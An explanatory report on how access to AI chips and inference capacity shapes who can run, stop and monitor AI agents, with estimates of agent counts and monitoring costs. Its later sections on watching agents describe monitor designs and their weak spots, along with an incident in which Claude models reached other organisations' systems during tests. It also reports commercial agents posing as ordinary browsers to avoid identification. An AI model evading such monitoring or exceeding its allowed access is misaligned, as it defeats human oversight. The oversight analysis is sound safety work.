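# How access to hardware and computing power shapes who can run and oversee AI agents

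## What an agent needs to run, and where it can be controlled

An AI agent is an AI model placed in a program that lets it take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a robot's limbs. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent asked to fix a software fault may open dozens of files, edit several, run the tests, read the errors and edit again before it reports back. Each step requires computation on a physical machine, usually one with specialised AI chips. Whoever owns that machine, rents it out or can cut its power therefore has some control over the agent, regardless of the agent's instructions.

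The model at the centre of an agent consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and for a leading model it takes thousands of chips. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time someone uses it. The weights are stored as a file that can be copied, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, which anyone may download. "Compute" means the processing power and memory that chips supply, and loosely the chips themselves.

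### One step of an agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, is a useful example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an insider's account of how it works. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces a piece of software. The harness, which is the program around the model, runs on the user's computer. It combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders it may change, and the user's request into the context, the text the model receives. The harness then sends the context over the internet to a server that hosts the model.

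The server turns the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model produces new tokens one after another. Early in a task, these usually form a tool request, in this case a command that prints the README, rather than a reply to the user. The harness runs the command on the user's computer, adds the output to the context and sends everything back to the server. The model can then read the file and request an edit. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of requesting another tool.

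The model does nothing between calls, so an agent of this kind stops if someone closes the harness or if the server refuses the next request. The harness and the server may run on machines owned by different parties. Codex works with any server that accepts its request format, and the server's address is a setting, so a user can keep the harness and change who supplies the inference.

The loop's total input grows quickly because each request includes the whole history. If every step adds *k* tokens, then over *n* steps the model takes in *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), or *kn*(*n* + 1)/2, tokens. After a hundred steps of 1,000 tokens, the context holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has taken in about five million. Servers reduce the computation by storing the work already done on the unchanged beginning of the context, so that, as Bolin explains, computation grows roughly linearly. The harness also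 replaces a long history with a shorter one before the context exceeds the model's limit.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. The cost came mainly from re-reading input rather than producing new output. It was also hard to predict. On the same problem, a model's most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. These ratios are for coding, and an agent that books restaurant tables may well use fewer tokens. Still, a machine that comfortably serves many chatbot users will serve far fewer agents.

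### Four places an agent can run

"Where the agent runs" is slightly ambiguous because the harness and the model can run on different machines. An ordinary laptop can run a harness, but inference needs scarce hardware, so the location of inference settles most questions of control.

Inference most commonly runs in the model company's data centre, which it may lease from a larger company. Because the model company runs the model, it can see every input and output. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on how outsiders might keep track of agents, distinguishes between keeping logs, which help investigators after an incident, and checking activity as it happens, which lets the company pause an agent without storing anything. The difference matters to business customers, many of whom pay for a promise that the company will keep no record. The company can also slow an agent by limiting its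 requests, or stop it by suspending the account.

A few model developers have influence well beyond their own products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the harness, and the customer decides what triggers an agent and which actions need approval. OpenAI could cut off inference, HubSpot could withdraw the product, and the customer could disable the agent, but neither HubSpot nor the customer sees everything the other has contributed.

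Some agents give users little documented control. Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that act on their own had none. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so some of the missing controls may exist but be undocumented.

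Control is divided differently when a customer downloads an open-weight model and runs both it and the harness on servers rented from a compute provider. The customer holds the logs and the fine controls, and the model's maker is not involved. The provider knows how many chips the customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through them, according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. None of that reveals what the agents are doing. The provider can switch off the servers, but this stops every agent and every other program on them. Law and contract determine whether providers must look more closely or turn customers away.

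When an agent's model runs on the user's own machine, there is no outside provider, and only the user can log the inference, slow it or shut it down. This option becomes more practical as developers make small models more capable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes a growing shift of inference to local, privately controlled hardware, helped by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

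Outsiders still control the services that an agent calls through its tools. A bank, a mail service or a shop sees the requests it receives and can refuse them. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that such services admit only agents that carry an identifier, but acknowledges that an agent could evade the rule by using a website the way a person does. Some commercial agents already do this. Six of the 30 agents in the index presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

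A robot normally does at least the computation for balance and collision avoidance on board, because these cannot wait for a distant server. If the robot has no remote link, its logs stay on board until somebody retrieves them, and only a person within reach can slow or stop it. With a link, a manufacturer or fleet operator may be able to collect logs, lower the speed limit, send new software or order a halt. Cutting the link may not stop the robot, because the onboard model can keep running without it. Cutting the computation can be dangerous, since a coding agent that loses its server leaves a half-edited file, but a walking robot that loses its computer may fall on someone. Robots therefore need an emergency stop, a control that brings the machine to a safe state whatever its software is doing.

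### Why chips became a point of control

The idea of governing AI through its hardware predates the current generation of agents. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is its founding statement, and credits an earlier outline from 2018. The paper starts from the three technical ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, as are the weights of a trained model. Once published, they cost almost nothing to copy, and no government can recall them. Compute, by contrast, depends on chips, which are physical objects housed in buildings, and while one person uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can.

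Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why this makes compute governable:

- Chips in bulk are detectable. Large-scale AI takes thousands of them, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw a great deal of power. The paper cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. An operator could hide one underground, though, and a satellite photograph does not show what the chips inside are computing.
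- They are excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it from the network or the power supply.
- They are quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, which is hardly possible with the talent of a research team.
- Their supply is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

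Of these, excludability affects a running agent most directly, and it is the only one that holds for a single chip. The others weaken quickly as the scale shrinks.

Governments could use these properties for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building and running powerful systems. Cloud companies might have to identify large customers, or an international registry might track each chip from the factory. Allocation means changing who gets compute, such as by subsidising academic researchers or by holding chips in a public reserve and releasing them slowly. Enforcement means preventing or responding to violations. A regulator could deny chips to an offender, and more ambitious designs would build limits into the hardware, so that chips could not be joined into very large clusters or would stop working unless several parties approved.

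The paper calls these hardware designs highly speculative, and not all of its authors endorsed every measure in it. They warned that the same tools could expose private data and concentrate power in whoever operates them, and they advised leaving small-scale computing alone. Several worked at OpenAI, which had an obvious stake in the rules, and Heim and colleagues told readers that it was healthy to be suspicious of this.

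### From training to inference

Sastry and colleagues chose to focus mainly on monitoring training because it was the only stage at which a dangerous model required a large, visible, expensive installation. They knew that most AI compute already went to inference, but that total was spread across very many users who each needed little. A single copy of a model could run on hardware too modest for anyone to find, and thieves could steal weights and run them out of sight.

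Lawmakers have also focused on training. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls the result "a governance of training" and notes that neither threshold imposes any duty on inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most hardware proposals also monitor or limit training runs.

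Agents strain this arrangement because much of what they can do depends on computation after training, known as inference. A model can use more inference to reason for longer, try several solutions and check its work. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below both legal thresholds, would perform as if it had been trained with nearly 10²⁷ when given 10,000 times the usual inference, because four factors of ten, times 0.7, add 2.8 to the exponent. The rule is rough, and many methods of spending extra inference stop helping after a point. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) gives a real example: the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's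 o1. It adds that one agent task can involve hundreds of model calls, whose combined inference can far exceed the computation used in training.

Ord's argument suggests that, for the most capable agents, control over chips may matter more once the danger no longer lies in a single training run. If an agent needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Chips then limit the use of agents as well as their creation, because anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model still has to pay for inference. But the chips become harder to find, since inference can easily be spread over many sites, while training benefits greatly from being in one.

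Compression has the opposite effect, because it lets agents of a given ability run on cheaper and cheaper machines. As Heim and colleagues had already pointed out, controls on hardware still strongly constrain anyone who wants the best agents available at the time, but they become less effective against anyone content with a fixed level of ability, even a dangerous one.

Ansari rated twenty tools for overseeing inference, from monitoring to enforcement, and found that fifteen relied on technology already in commercial use. None held up against a capable state running its own agents, and the ratings cover only large commercial providers, not home computers. How well an agent can be overseen therefore depends heavily on where it runs, and four questions help compare the possible places.

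Running an agent takes model weights, or permission to use someone else's, and hardware that can run them. The number of agents a party can run depends on its chips and on how many tokens each agent consumes. One party may see every word in an agent's context, another only the hours of chip time on a bill, and a third only the requests that reach its own website. A party may be able to stop agents one at a time or only all at once, and from a distance or only by hand. If an agent has a body, there is also the question of what position it is left in when it is stopped.

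## How many agents a large AI company can run

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. By 5 September its agents had settled one of them by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and that the search took 88 hours.

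The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Over 88 hours, that averages roughly 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 for each of 10,000 agents. The speed per agent probably varied, because the number of agents changed during the run. About 100 of them had first solved a related question, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the researchers used Codex to share each group's most useful findings with the other groups. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model while its training continued.

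OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price, but nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run.

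Some mathematicians dispute how OpenAI reached its result so quickly. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports a complaint from Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had spent months on an unpublished proof. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work before he released it, but could not rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products had helped improve its models. The suspicion arises partly because a company that runs the AI models a researcher uses can see the researcher's drafts, and may also have enough chips to finish the work first.

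### Counting in human working days

OpenAI does not publish how many agents it could run, so judging whether 10,000 was a lot for the company requires an outside estimate. Denain, Ho and Sevilla made one for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). They count in "digital workers", each equal to enough AI output to match one person's working day on tasks that AI can already do.

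Epoch AI started from press reports suggesting that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison, and that about 44 per cent of this capacity, or roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to inference. Chips seldom reach their rated speed when running a model, so Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 per cent of it, which gives around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion weights to process each token, with two operations per weight, and so needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

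A second method starts from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Customers who call the model from their own software might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. The estimate combines the two methods and has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Converting tokens into a number of workers is much harder, and Denain and colleagues did it in two ways. The first uses an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing the daily output of 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but this assumes that a token from GPT-5 accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that gauges AI systems' abilities by how long the same tasks take people. On a task that takes a person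 an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, eight hours of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same daily output equals the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

The two conversions together gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the median deserves little weight on its own. A cruder method, which divides the available computation by a guess at how much a human brain performs, gives only about 100,000. These estimates do not mean that OpenAI could have replaced that many employees, because there were many jobs GPT-5 could not do at all.

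The token count is more reliable than the conversion, and it is enough to show the relative size of the Navier–Stokes run. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second. The 10,000 agents wrote at less than 0.2 per cent of that rate, and OpenAI's chips, at their pace of a year earlier, would have produced the agents' entire output in about ten minutes. The internal model may well need more computation per token than GPT-5 did, so the run's share of computing power was probably larger than its share of tokens.

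### Who uses the chips

OpenAI's supply has also grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading American developers were using for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
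| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The conversion to H100s compares peak calculating speeds, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s in the method Epoch AI (2026) describes. The developers rarely say which chips they have, so the researchers estimated the numbers from electrical power, spending and press reports. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because the parent companies also use their chips for many other purposes.

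OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000, which is 1.8 times the number in the October estimate. If everything else in that estimate stayed the same, the median would rise to about 13 million digital workers. This figure is also a year out of date. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

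Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers together used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15 per cent. Smaller developers, companies serving open-weight models, and the systems that choose adverts and videos probably account for much of the rest. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the industry's. If two companies started with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their own every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years.

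OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Anthropic has also agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI does not operate. Counting these machines might raise OpenAI's total compute, including compute for research and training, by about a quarter. So although the model company decides what most of these agents may do, another company could often switch off the machines they run on.

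### What one rack can do

To estimate how much hardware a given group of agents needs, one has to look beyond a company's total output to what happens inside a rack, a cabinet of linked AI chips that works as one machine. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) models this in detail for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, which have 72 chips each. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 of these racks by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

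The calculation assumes that all these racks serve Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model. It has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them to produce each token. At half a byte per weight, the whole model takes up 500 gigabytes.

A rack answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and saves the intermediate results in the KV cache. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch the model's weights and the KV cache from memory again. Prefill speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate, while decoding speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is how fast data moves from memory to the circuits that calculate.

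Suppose a GB200 rack handles *B* requests together, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. Reading takes about 1 millisecond of calculation per request, or *B* milliseconds in all. To write, the rack must fetch the weights 1,000 times, which takes about 868 milliseconds, but each fetch serves every request in the batch. Fetching each request's own notes adds 0.5 milliseconds per request, and the calculation for writing adds about as much.

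Good server software overlaps the two stages, so that the chips read the next batch while memory is busy with the current one. The time for a batch is then whichever is longer, the calculation or the movement of data:

time in milliseconds = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*)

Reading memory and calculating take equal time at a batch of about 870 requests. With a smaller batch, the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory, so adding requests raises the rack's output and takes little extra time. With a larger batch, calculation is the limit, and output stays at 1,000 tokens per 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second. Operators can also generate text faster with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass. This helps only while memory is the limit.

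Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its full model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that the chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated calculating speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth. With these corrections, a GB200 rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second at short contexts.

Long contexts severely reduce output. The rack must compare each token with all the tokens before it, so the work of reading grows faster than the length of the text. The notes also take longer to fetch. Making the context 16 times as long, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, cuts output across all the racks to a fortieth, from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million.

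Epoch AI took 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed that users accept. At that speed, 10,000 agents need 350,000 tokens a second. Dividing the world totals evenly over 48,000 racks gives the following:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output of all racks, per second | Output per rack, per second | Agents per rack | Racks for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 11,900 | about 1 |
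| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 | about 3 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 300 | about 34 |

The middle row is closest to the average request from a coding agent, although long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens. Even 34 racks are less than a thousandth of the number Nvidia had sold.

The estimate of 34 racks may be too low, because OpenAI's internal model is probably far more expensive to run than Kimi K2.6. Willison's figure implies a public price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $4 for Kimi K2.6. Prices include profit, so they are a poor guide to cost, but if the whole difference were cost, the estimate would rise to 425 racks, which is still under 1 per cent of the total.

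However, the calculation treats every request as new, although an agent mostly sends back text that the server has already processed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a set of coding-agent sessions in which servers could reuse more than 95 per cent of the stored notes. Reuse saves a great deal of calculation, but the notes must be stored between steps. By Epoch AI's figures, they take about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. Ten thousand agents with contexts that long would need 45 terabytes for notes alone, and a GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. Even if reading required no computation, the notes would fill about four racks, unless the operator moved some to slower memory. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) connects this rereading with the worsening shortage of memory chips.

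The same figures give a second estimate for OpenAI as a whole. The 48,000 racks are equivalent to about 8 million H100s, and OpenAI's inference chips to 870,000, or 11 per cent as many. If OpenAI's chips could run as many agents per unit of computing power as the racks, the company could have run about 1.6 million agents with long contexts at the end of 2025, or about 60 million with short ones, on a model like Kimi K2.6. With a model that needed ten times as much computing power per agent, the range would be 160,000 to 6 million. The October estimate of 7 million digital workers falls within the first range and just above the second. This is mildly reassuring, since the two methods share few assumptions beyond the number of chips.

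Li and Bye (2026) made a newer, longer-range estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They calculated how many AI chips could be built with the fast memory due to ship from 2025 through 2027, because memory limits chip production, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models. Each agent is one session that never stops, so it works as many hours a week as about four full-time employees. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. These totals are for the whole world and assume that all the new chips run agents. Delays in building data centres could mean that the world reaches them later.

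### More agents or more thinking

The number of agents a company runs means little unless we also know how much thinking each one does. If a company's chips generate *R* tokens a second and a task takes *T* tokens, the company completes *R*/*T* tasks a second, whether it uses a few fast agents or many slow ones. OpenAI's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025 would have been enough for between 19 and 190 million coding tasks that would each take a person an hour, or for about 146 efforts the size of the Navier–Stokes run.

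In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) considers what happens when a company finishes training a new model. The chips used for training become free to run copies of it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there could be millions. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the company can run a hundredth as many copies, or run them all at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, it completes a hundredth as many tasks per day.

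Smaller batches finish sooner but lower the rack's total output, because the time spent fetching weights is shared among fewer requests. In the simplified formula above, a batch of 870 requests takes 1.3 seconds and a batch of 100 takes 0.92 seconds. Each request in the smaller batch finishes only 1.4 times as fast, while the rack's total output drops to a sixth. A company in a hurry may accept that loss. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will run about a million copies of its model at 50 times human thinking speed for its own research, using 6 per cent of its compute, mostly on chips specialised for inference.

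Ord expects more thinking to help most on tasks with objectively checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and on long tasks with many steps. The Navier–Stokes problem fit both descriptions, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Once longer thinking by a single agent stops helping, one way to keep benefiting from more computing power is to run many agents that try different approaches and exchange results, as OpenAI did. The company has not published how a smaller group would have performed.

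Ord argues that if the first AI systems to match people at a job need enormous amounts of inference, they may cost more than the people do. Society would then adopt them gradually, and governments and safety researchers could study them before they spread. This argument weakens as inference gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, a system that costs a hundred times a human wage would match the wage in less than two years.

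Access also becomes more unequal. When everybody used the same model in the same way, rich and poor customers got much the same answers. Now customers can get better answers by paying for more inference, and Ord points out that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the models that used the most. Stolen weights may be less useful for running a large business, but for the same reason they may be worth more to someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about how to obtain a biological weapon. That person could afford a short burst of heavy inference but not a permanent workforce of agents.

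Ord warns that a developer can use large amounts of inference internally, including to train better models, so that its best unreleased system pulls ahead without anyone outside knowing. He notes that under the EU's AI Act, the duties tied to the training threshold begin only when the company places the model on the European market. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run started work on 1 September, using an internal model that OpenAI had been training only since 28 August. Outsiders learned of the run because OpenAI chose to announce the result on 8 September. OpenAI says that it kept the agents isolated and monitored throughout, as in its other tests of frontier models.

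### If demand outruns the chips

In its May model, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, as companies installed more chips and the chips improved. In the later *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li counts memory and the links between chips as well as calculating speed, and finds that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

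Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, based on both the number of tokens Google processes and the publication Exponential View's estimate of the total for all providers. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI looked at programmers, the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every programmer in the world who uses AI daily did so at one of these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

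Whether the chips could meet that demand depends heavily on context length. With short contexts, the racks could supply 20 billion tokens a second, which is ample. With the longest, they could supply only 500 million, well short of the upper figure for demand. In the middle case they supply 6 billion. If demand grows tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in about five months from the higher starting point and about three years from the lower.

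But the growth figures are weak evidence for a shortage. Google's tokens include short search summaries, many of which a small model can write, and a tenfold rise in tokens from small models does not mean a tenfold rise in the need for chips. The totals also mix input with output, and input that a server has already stored takes little computing power to process again. Prices changed over the period too, so some of the growth reflects cheaper tokens rather than greater willingness to pay. Epoch AI acknowledges all of these points except the one about stored input, and calls its estimates highly uncertain.

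The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy times. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply. The shortage may not last. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the new capacity earned money at current prices, AI companies would have to take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas their recent growth points to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At that rate, either prices will fall a long way or many of the agents that the new capacity could run will have no work.

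If the shortage persists, ordinary users would probably not lose AI altogether. Epoch AI expects them to move to smaller models, which it expects to match today's best models soon, while the largest models go to work that justifies the price, such as programming. The people priced out would be those who need the best model, with long contexts and many agents, and cannot earn the money back. A university group that wanted to repeat the Navier–Stokes run at GPT-6 Astra's public price would need $6.5 million for the output tokens alone. Outside researchers who want to test how thousands of agents behave together would have the same cost, and would pay more if they used a model to read what the agents write.

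## What it takes to watch thousands of agents

An agent that writes 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million tokens a day. A person who reads 375 words a minute for eight hours reads about 240,000 tokens. Keeping up with one agent would take twelve or thirteen full-time readers, and keeping up with 10,000 agents, the number in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, would take about 126,000. Giving the readers weekends off would raise that to about 176,000.

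Even this estimate is optimistic, because few people can read code or mathematics that fast and the count covers only what the agents write. To understand why an agent deleted a file, a reviewer may also need to see the documents and web pages the agent read beforehand. One person would need about 540,000 working days to read what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, so software must have done nearly all of the monitoring that OpenAI reports.

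Reading a random 1 per cent of sessions would take 1,260 people, which a large company could afford. Sampling works reasonably well for learning about agents' habits, but it is very poor at catching rare disasters, because the chance of finding a problem depends on how often it occurs. If a fault occurs in *n* separate sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 95 per cent for a fault that occurs in 300 sessions and 1 per cent for a single break-in.

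### Models as readers

Models read much faster than they write. In theory, the rack described earlier can read 8 million tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, or about 5.2 million at the speeds that chips reached in tests. Ten thousand agents together write 350,000 tokens a second. At that tested speed, a monitor the same size as the agents could read all of it with about 7 per cent of one rack, and a whole rack could keep up with nearly 150,000 agents.

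This is a minimum, since a monitor that reads each passage once and in isolation will misjudge many of them. A command to erase a folder, for example, may be something the user requested 100,000 tokens earlier. If the monitor checks each agent after every 1,000 tokens and rereads a history of 128,000 tokens each time, it has to read 45 million tokens a second. That takes at least nine racks, and possibly close to the 34 that the agents need with histories that long, because long texts take more work per token. Reusing stored notes avoids most of that computation, but the monitor's notes, like the agents', would fill the memory of about four racks.

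The monitor may also need to reason before it gives a verdict. If it writes 100 tokens for every 1,000 it reads, monitoring short passages still takes only about a tenth of a rack. If its reasoning is as long as the agents', watching them takes about as much computing power as running them.

False alarms create work for human reviewers. The 10,000 agents produce about 3 million passages of 10,000 tokens each a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one passage in a thousand raises 3,000 false alarms a day, and 126 people would have to work full time just to read the flagged passages. If three passages a day show real misconduct and the monitor catches all of them, about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. Reviewers who see so few genuine alarms will probably start to dismiss alarms without much thought.

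Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. This quick search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident.

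The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the four already known. If the average transcript had 10,000 tokens, a person would need about 380,000 working days to read the 9.2 million, while the rack above could read them in about five hours. But the fourth incident dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August. Even if reviewing logs becomes much cheaper, it cannot stop an agent that has already acted.

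### A watcher for one agent

The costs are different for someone running a single agent. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The supervisor, called the Watcher, is a second copy of OpenClaw that does no tasks of its own. Plug-ins in the working agent send the Watcher the working agent's context, its messages and a record of each tool it uses. If the Watcher detects a dangerous course of action, it signals the working agent to pause and ask the user for confirmation.

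ClawKeeper also puts safety rules into the agent's instructions and fixed checks into its software. Liu and colleagues consider the separate Watcher the strongest of these protections, because an agent under an attacker's influence has no authority over it. Keeping the two programs separate also means neither has to trade safety against finishing the task.

When OpenClaw and the Watcher both run on the user's machine, the load is roughly that of two OpenClaws, because the Watcher is a full agent and a home computer cannot share each fetch of a model's weights among thousands of requests, as a rack does. If the model runs in a data centre, most of the extra cost will appear on the user's token bill. The benefit of running both agents locally is that the data stays on the device and the Watcher can also inspect local files.

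A hosted Watcher can supervise many agents at once without adding computing load to the users' machines, and its operator can update the safety rules for everyone together. But each user's session information goes to a remote server, so an individual has to choose between paying about twice as much and letting somebody else read what the agent does.

Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, and it stopped 85 to 90 per cent in every category. The best competing tool in each category stopped 45 to 70 per cent. With only 20 attacks per category, a score of 90 per cent means 18 successes, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 70 to 99 per cent. The scores are for all the protections together, so they do not isolate the Watcher's contribution. Every case was an attack, so the test did not measure how often ClawKeeper raises false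 alarms during ordinary work, which largely determines whether users leave such a tool switched on.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A company with thousands of agents can build much better monitors than this, but outsiders need a way to judge them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

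Anthropic divides its internal oversight into asynchronous monitoring, in which software checks agents' logs after they have acted, and blocking interventions, which can prevent an action. Blocking interventions include sandboxes that isolate agents from other systems, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that stop suspicious activity. Asynchronous monitoring may be enough for damage that people can repair, such as a bad edit to a program, but it comes too late to prevent a theft of model weights.

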